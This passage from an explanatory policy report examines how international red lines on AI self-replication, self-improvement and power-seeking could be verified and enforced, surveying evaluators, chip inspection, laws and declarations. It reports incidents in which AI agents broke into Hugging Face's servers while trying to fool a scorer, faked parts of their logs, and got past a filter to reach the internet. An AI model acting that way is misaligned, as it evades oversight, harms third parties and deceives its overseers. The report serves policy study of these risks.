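Apollo's project comes closest to checking a red line, because one of the claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. But Apollo depends on OpenAI for records and access to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI-safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

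*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the choice of evaluators but finds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. Such analysis would matter most for a red line on conduct, but the announced scope does not include it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, concluding that an investigation is not independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. That is a fair standard for enforcing a treaty, though OpenAI started these pilots voluntarily.

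Even when investigators have access to the evidence, it can be hard to review. One person spending a minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident would need about 29 working weeks, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

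### Who pays the evaluator

The companies choose their evaluators, and some evaluators have other business with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 and that Anthropic will pay directly for the work. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators asked in an open letter for a stricter rule, under which embedded evaluators would have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

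METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In October it published its own terms, which include private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI had published different principles in September, which include time for the developer to fix problems before the evaluator publishes, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a software flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a red line that an agent has already crossed, because other states would want to know at once.

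METR's work on self-improvement shows that a company can withhold much from the public even when it lets evaluators see a lot. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The plausible range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

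Readers can't check that judgement, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because evidence that a red line on self-improvement has been crossed may also show others how to cross it. A treaty would therefore need inspectors whom states trust to read what the public can't.

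### Institutes and incident reports

Government testing institutes could fill that role, since they don't compete with the companies. But their shared methods don't yet cover AI agents, the systems that matter most here. In July, NAAIMES (2026), apparently the network of national AI safety institutes, published a guide to good evaluation practice, which Singapore's institute hosts. The guide leaves out adversarial testing and the evaluation of agents. For agents it refers readers to other guidance, because testers also have to consider how reliably an agent performs, what software surrounds the model and how they isolate it, the step where the problem at OpenAI in July began.

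The institutes are closer to agreeing on what evaluators should disclose. A Canadian government page, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends maximum transparency by default and enough detail for others to judge a test and, where feasible, repeat it. In practice, companies have had more control over disclosure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, but they approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR assessed each company as a whole, at intervals, rather than waiting for a product launch. This approach is worth copying in a treaty because it makes it harder for a company to present one model for testing while it uses a more dangerous one internally.

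Incident reports could reveal what no one had tested for. IDAIS asked in Venice for incident reporting, central databases of AI incidents and agreed tripwires. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish a register of serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign. He believes that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes and provide little evidence about existential risk. He may be right, but a register would help to settle the question by showing whether such incidents become rarer as engineering improves.

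A developer can report only what it has noticed. Hugging Face knew of the July attack before OpenAI did, so the rules should also let victims report.

### What one state could see of another

Everything so far depends on a developer cooperating or its own government being able to make it cooperate. Rivals such as the US and China also have to check each other's claims. The registration of models and large training runs that the Beijing scientists wanted would also help foreign inspectors, who could compare what a state has declared with what they find.

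Inspectors could find the hardware used to train a leading model, because training takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, in large buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and inspectors can count the chips inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods of verification were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. They saw this as reason enough to hope for ambitious agreements, given enough political will.

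The inspectors would have much more trouble seeing what the chips compute. A data centre looks the same whether it is training a translation model or the drug company's next agent. One way to check a declared training run is for the developer to save the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved version, so that it can't swap one later. The inspectors then pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation on machines that both sides trust and check that the results match the saved versions.

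If the developer cheated in 1% of the intervals, checking 300 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The arithmetic is the same as in the test of the drug agent, but the inspectors can rely on the result more because they choose the intervals at random, and inspection can't alter a computation that the developer has already recorded.

Even a perfect audit of this kind would establish only how the developer made the model, not whether the model seeks power once it runs. It would also miss runs on undeclared chips and anything that happens after a model file leaves the site. Inspectors can't count copies of software the way they count missiles. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run it privately, and the small models that Anthropic tested on cheap household devices would never appear in an inventory of data centres.

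### Hardware that doesn't exist yet

Researchers have proposed building part of the inspection into AI chips. Secure components called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would check what a chip is doing and report on it, or block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states, ideally including all those able to make such chips, add these components to at least a significant fraction of their data-centre chips. Each state would then use them to show the others that it follows the agreed rules. In a more ambitious version, the chips themselves would enforce an international set of rules.

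A state that buys such chips from a rival has to trust that they contain no hidden backdoors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of verification, lists detecting backdoors in large numbers of chips as one of the problems to solve. Another is that a model can give slightly different results when an inspector repeats the same computation, and a cheat could use that difference to hide violations. Inspectors also need to account for all of a data centre's computing time, which is harder when a developer repeats operations, since the repeats could hide secret work. Because technology can fail, the layers also include people. A whistleblower can reveal an undeclared data centre that chip monitoring misses, if other states can protect them from their own government.

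By the autumn of 2026 these tools were still mostly plans. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI development deliberately across all companies, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (letter reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, urged governments to invest more in hardware verification so that it could support a future deal between the US and China. A finished design would still not cover the chips already in use, so states would have to rely on inspectors and informants while they replaced those chips.

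### The traces that each red line leaves

An AI system that copies itself to another computer makes a file transfer, which is conspicuous unless the model is small, and uses computing power that somebody pays for. The network's owner or the cloud company renting out the server may notice either one. Treaty inspectors probably won't, so they would depend on these companies to keep records and report unusual activity.

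If the rule depends on human approval, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a copy breaks it, because the developer keeps the record of approval. They need less inside information under the alternative wording, which concerns copies on machines that the operator can't switch off, because someone who finds a suspicious copy can trace the operator and ask them to shut it down.

Self-improvement is hard to detect from outside a company. Inspectors may be able to tell that a company is training a new model, which the rule allows, but they can't see whether people or AI systems designed it. METR needed eleven weeks of internal data and interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up one company that cooperated.

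Power-seeking is easiest to detect from outside when an agent breaks into someone else's computers, because the victim has its own records. Outsiders cannot see an agent take over machines inside its own company. An agent that gains influence through contracts and payments leaves many visible signs, but they look like ordinary business. In these last two cases, an inspector has to compare a list of what the agent was allowed to do with a log of what it did, and only the company has these records.

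The agent may also have access to the log, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident faked parts of theirs. A log would count as evidence only if developers sent it, while the agent was still working, to a machine that no agent can administer.

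## What binds developers and governments today

As of early December 2026, no treaty forbids AI systems from copying themselves or seeking power. The existing rules and commitments are a European law, several American state laws, companies' own safety policies, and a series of declarations. If the drug company's agent copied itself onto a hospital's server, the consequences for its developer would depend on where the developer sells the model, how much computing power went into training it, and whether anyone was hurt.

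| Instrument | Who is bound | Does it name self-replication, power-seeking or loss of control? | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, others since | No | The companies | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Anthropic | Self-improvement, as "dramatic acceleration" of AI research | Anthropic, with some outside review | None under the policy itself |
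| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version of April 2025 | OpenAI | Self-improvement, with replication as a research topic | OpenAI | None under the policy itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version of September 2025 | Google | Automated AI research, and models that resist control | Google | None under the policy itself |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | All three, mostly in the code | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible recall of the model |
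| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Loss of control | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Loss of control | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | States that ratify it | No | A conference of the member states | No international penalty |
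| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | Nobody in law | Human control, as a principle | Nobody | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Not among its reported terms | Outside auditors and company boards | None in law |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | At least six states and nine companies, politically | Loss of control | National authorities and independent evaluators | None specified |

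At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement recognising that AI evading human oversight could pose severe risks, and gave autonomous replication without human approval as an example. The wording resembles the Beijing red line, which scientists had written two months earlier. However, the statement does not prohibit anything, and China did not sign it.

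The companies' own Seoul promise was stricter in one respect. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no one outside the company can enforce the promise.

### The European code

The EU AI Act draws red lines around certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but for general-purpose models it imposes duties on developers. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to consider.

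The more detailed code of practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to examine four risks for every model of this kind. One is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The code lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking as possible sources of that risk, which brings it closer to the Beijing list than any other text with legal weight.

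If tests show that the drug company's agent can copy itself to a server its operator cannot reach, the developer has already crossed the line under the Beijing wording. Under the code, the developer estimates how likely such copying is in real use and holds the model back if the risk exceeds a limit the developer set for itself. The AI Office can challenge the estimate, and the Commission can restrict or recall the model. The developer may therefore sell an agent that can replicate if it makes a good enough case that the agent won't.

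Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026. For a company with a yearly turnover of €50 billion, a 3% fine would be €1.5 billion, which is enough to influence decisions. The larger weakness is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an experimental model, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to them. That argument would be much weaker for the rest, which ran on a model already on sale.

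The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar exemption for research. It is the only treaty in the table, and the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. States that ratify it must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It does not cover national security, and it was not written with self-replicating software in mind.

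### What American states require

The United States has no federal law of this kind, so states have acted first. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns.

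California's SB 53 counts a model that evades the control of its developer or user as a possible source of catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents took over servers at Hugging Face, but nobody was injured and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, so their developer may have had no duty under this law to report the incident to California.

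SB 53 does better on systems that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. A developer also violates the law if it ignores its own published framework, so its voluntary promises become enforceable. But a company can lower its exposure by promising less. The maximum fine of $1 million is also a weak deterrent, because a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten minutes.

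New York's RAISE Act follows the same model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also added a law. None of these laws prohibits developers from building a system that can replicate itself.

### How the companies' own limits have held

Of the company policies, OpenAI's framework sets the strictest limit on self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. The measurable sign of this is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level OpenAI would halt development, as it would at its critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI has set no such level for autonomous replication, which is only a research category. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor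 releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the company said it would rewrite its safety rules.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

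The argument for the change is reasonable. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones reach the dangerous capability first, and the careful company loses its influence over how the industry handles it. But if three closely matched companies all adopt this rule, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all three believe that pausing would be best. Each would pause only if it knew that the others would stop too, which requires an agreement and a way to verify it.

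Six months later, both companies stopped some of their work, as the table shows. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

| Company and announcement | What it paused | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August 2026 | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Yes, after two weeks |
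| OpenAI, 18 August 2026 | The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned | Yes, on 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August 2026 | Cyber evaluations involving outside parties, and training environments with higher risk | The training pause was for several weeks |
| OpenAI, by 25 September 2026 | All other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models | OpenAI gave no date, only a condition |

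OpenAI's September pause went furthest. An agent in a training run had got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, paused the other work in the table, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. One of the evaluator pilots it announced in mid-November covers its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that training at that scale had restarted or was about to.

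These pauses suggest that companies can stop work despite competition. Anthropic paused some training after it had withdrawn its pledge, and OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models while competing with other developers. But each company paused only part of its work, acted after something had gone wrong, and decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to continue. A red line on self-replication would have to work before the first escape and bind companies that would rather not stop.

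On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It has an advantage over most international declarations in that Google and Meta are part of it. An auditor could report that a company had ignored its own controls, but the accord's reported terms don't prohibit any AI behaviour outright.

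### The leaders' call

Governments that were not developing the leading models responded to the summer's incidents with their own one-page statement. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it in New York on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The statement (full text in the Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) refers to AI systems that got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It says AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

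The leaders call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They call on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They say UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

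The statement does not forbid any specific behaviour, so a government can sign it and still let its companies build every version of the drug agent. It leaves the thresholds to later negotiation and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also uses the weak verb "explore" for an institution that might one day inspect data centres. Even so, heads of government have now endorsed verification and capability thresholds, which until then mostly scientists had discussed.

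Twenty-two leaders had signed at launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In the list of names, Finland's president and prime minister both appear, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Finnish announcement, the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20 countries. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 besides the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's introduction to the statement, by Aguirre, gives 22.

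The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing from the September call. France's absence caused the most confusion. Two days after the launch, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned against reading it as opposition. President Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week, and in November he hosted a second declaration in Paris, which cites the leaders' call with approval. France signed the Paris declaration but does not appear among the September signatories. The call remains open to other leaders.

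Critics such as Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, think the international approach is too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the US could already enforce existing AI law and the laws against hacking. He argues that governments are losing control of companies, not the technology, and that prison terms for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' reckless behaviour.

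He is right that a break-in is illegal without a new treaty. But hacking laws usually require that a person meant to get in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to show that someone knew enough and let it happen. Civil liability is easier to establish, since a victim can often win damages by proving carelessness, and the alerts that OpenAI did not act on would help prove it. Neither kind of law applies when an agent copies itself onto a machine that its own developer rents.

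### The Paris Call

The second declaration came out of a meeting that Macron held at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many by video. This time companies signed alongside governments. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the text.

In it, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". This coverage is a real gain because most rules start when a product goes on sale, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. But the phrase "within their control" limits the commitment, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that has escaped to somebody else's server.

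The signatories also agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating models, with attention to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law has to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm across borders. The parties also recognised the value of sharing information about failures of AI control and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on such incidents would help.

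The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. The French Center for AI Safety, a lead organiser of the Global Call, told The Next Web that the declaration lacks teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué included neither a timetable nor sanctions.

Even the list of signatories is in doubt. The Dutch government names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* list only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Leaders of those three attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch list may include attendees who didn't sign. Japan's prime minister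 stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which doesn't sound like the position of a new signatory. Six is the safer count until Japan, Sierra Leone or the United Kingdom confirms that it signed.

Nine companies are on the Dutch list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and press reports add a tenth, the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google, Meta and China did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

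### Washington

The United States has consistently and publicly opposed international rules on AI. In September 2025, two days after Maria Ressa presented the Global Call in New York, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, during a visit to the UN, Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI, and he said the same week that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

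He repeated this in November 2026, at the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same remarks, he called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people have to watch.

He objects to rules that an international body would set or enforce, but he has signed a domestic accord with companies and negotiated directly with Beijing. A red line that two governments agreed on and each enforced at home would fit that position better than one that a UN agency administered.

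### Beijing

China has been friendlier to international institutions. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a headquarters planned for Shanghai. Chinese officials want the UN to have a central role and poorer countries to get more of the technology.

China has also named the dangers more explicitly than most governments. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from people. This covers both behaviours that the Beijing scientists had singled out that spring. But the framework is guidance and imposes no penalty. China's international proposals deal mainly with development, cooperation and standards, and have not included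 a ban on self-replication or power-seeking. China also did not join the leaders' call or the Paris Call.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on a new dialogue in the autumn of 2026. Their negotiators discussed AI on 20 September during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Trump and Xi Jinping met that week, and on 25 September Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing simply calls an AI dialogue, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

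In a speech in New York shortly before he travelled to China, Bessent said the two governments expected to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him at length in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent described the incident channel as something the two sides were still setting up. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that the Trump–Xi meeting planned for Shenzhen was meant to advance the dialogue.

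That meeting took place on 19 November and produced an understanding about weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent described the two presidents' agreement to CNBC. He said people must "always be involved" when AI makes military decisions, and AI must not carry out major military operations autonomously. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi proposed the countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement.

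This goes further than the earlier understanding between the two countries, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but there is no text, so each side can interpret it as it likes. For example, it is unclear whether a person is "involved" if an officer has ten seconds to approve a target that the system has picked. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Approvals given without time to think also weaken the red line on self-improvement.

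The understanding covers how armies use AI, not a company's agent that replicates or collects passwords. The incident channel might be useful for such an agent. If agents from an American company broke into servers in Shanghai, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack, and Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. Such a warning doesn't oblige either government to shut the agents down, let the other inspect anything, or admit how the agents got out.

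### The United Nations and the end-2026 deadline

The UN has two AI bodies, one that assesses the evidence and one where governments discuss it, but neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up in 2025 and co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". On 21 September, the day of the leaders' call, the panel published a brief on the loss of human control that described current safeguards as "unravelling". Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and the brief and invited experts from AI companies to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

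The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Johnson's report for the UN's news service, covers the opening. Guterres called for worldwide controls, and proposed a child-safety pledge for AI developers and public reporting of each company's carbon emissions and water and land use. More than 20 countries backed a network to help poorer states build their own expertise. Bengio told the meeting that models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them. Self-replication had to compete with all these broad concerns for the delegates' attention. A few days after the meeting closed, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

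The Global Call set governments a deadline of the end of 2026 to agree on red lines, and as of early December they have not done so. When the call came out, Gizmodo quoted its organisers as expecting any agreement to contain "a clear list of prohibitions", auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. The leaders' call contains no prohibitions on AI behaviour and only proposes to explore an institution that could carry out verification. The Paris Call includes a commitment on shutdown but no independent body to check it. The US and China share an unwritten understanding about military decisions.

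Governments also seem to have missed the organisers' more modest goal, a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states that starts treaty negotiations. The 20 countries behind the leaders' call would be the obvious group. They have a text, a list of names and the Secretary-General's support, but they have not started negotiating. A treaty without the US and China would leave out most of the leading developers, though its members could still bar non-compliant models from their markets.

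The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Unlike the leaders' call, the G20 includes both the US and China. The UN's Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May.

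## What enforcement would have to add

Suppose the drug company's agent copies itself onto a hospital's server in another country and the hospital notices. Authorities then have to establish that the copy breaks a rule, identify who is accountable, decide what happens next and impose a penalty. Somebody also has to repair the damage. Existing arrangements leave gaps at every step.

### From a finding to a repair

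No institution can officially find that an AI system has crossed a red line. The European Commission can find a breach of the AI Act and a court can find that a crime was committed, but nobody has the job of deciding whether a model copied itself without approval. METR investigated OpenAI's agents at the company's invitation, and its report has no legal force.

Attribution is harder still, because the hospital could blame either the drug company that ran the agent or the developer that trained it. Their contract may settle which of them pays, but the hospital isn't a party to it. If the developer published the model's weights, the hospital may never learn who ran the agent. Under international law, the developer's government is usually not responsible for what a private company does unless the government directed it. But the government must not knowingly let people use its territory to harm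 other states.

Space law has a stricter rule. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would make governments pay for damage done by AI copies that escape from developers on their territory, which would give them a strong reason to supervise those developers.

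A government can already act quickly against a company at home. According to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but took the models offline to comply. No authority can do this across borders. The UN Security Council could order states to act, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

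European laws and American state laws provide fines for companies. A government that lets its companies ignore a red line faces no penalty, because no government has accepted a red line. The victim also has to arrange the repairs. The hospital would have to clean its own servers and then sue, perhaps in a foreign court, and no state would have a duty to help it look for further copies.

Campaigners and strategists have proposed five ways to fill these gaps.

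| Proposal | Who must consent | How a powerful state could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Market access that depends on audited rules | The countries that buy AI | Retaliate with tariffs, or cut the buyers off from its own models |
| Treaty, national regulators and a technical body | Every state that is to be bound and inspected | Stay out, insist on consensus, or veto UN action |
| Licensing with liability | One country's lawmakers | Decline to legislate, and attract companies that dislike licences |
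| Control of the chip supply | The few states that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them | Make its own chips, or buy smuggled ones |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody | Protect its data centres better, or threaten to retaliate |

### Closing the market

In Beijing, IDAIS proposed that states exclude AI from any country whose rules failed an international audit. The audit would examine the government's rules rather than a company's product, so a careful developer could lose its foreign customers because its government regulates badly. That would give the developer a reason to lobby for stricter rules at home. In Venice, IDAIS added that states should recognise one another's safety frameworks, which would spare developers a different procedure in every market.

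Buyers could start this without the consent of the seller's government, which is a great advantage while Washington opposes international rules. But they might not go through with it, because the models they would have to exclude may be the best in the world, and their hospitals and companies would lose access to them. The seller's government can also cut off the supply first, as Washington did in June. President Macron responded that American companies could lose value if their government switched off access like a light.

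The Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of the precedents in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, suggests that buyers can keep to a trade restriction. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted members' trade in them with countries outside the agreement. Every UN member state eventually joined. It helped that substitutes were becoming available and that richer members paid part of the cost for poorer ones. Buyers of AI would need substitutes too, so a threat to stop buying from a violator is more believable when several compliant developers compete. Such a threat has no effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

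### A treaty with inspectors

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* imagine enforcement on three levels. A treaty would set the same prohibitions everywhere, so that companies could not escape them by moving. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write standard audit methods and check independently whether systems from any company or country comply. The organisers think the existing network of government AI safety institutes could do part of this work.

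The body IDAIS proposes would first bring national authorities together to agree on registering models, disclosing information and setting tripwires. It would set standards for verification only later.

The IAEA can find violations, but it has little power to punish them. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material and report to a board of governments, which can refer a state to the Security Council. An AI agency built the same way might find that an American or Chinese developer had crossed a red line, but that developer's government could then veto any response by the Council.

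Supporters of such an agency can point to Syria for a partial answer. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks there. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted to give their own organisation this task, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria lost little, but other states could base their own sanctions on an official finding. National AI regulators and trading partners could use the agency's findings in the same way.

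The members could do this only because they could decide by vote. UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 required consensus, so any country could block an agreement. Seven countries proposed negotiating a rulebook, but the conference instead agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

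### Licences, damages and chips

A country can require licences without waiting for a treaty. A developer would need permission to train or run systems above a threshold, and the regulator could withdraw that permission if the safeguards failed. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to compensate victims even if they couldn't prove it had been careless.

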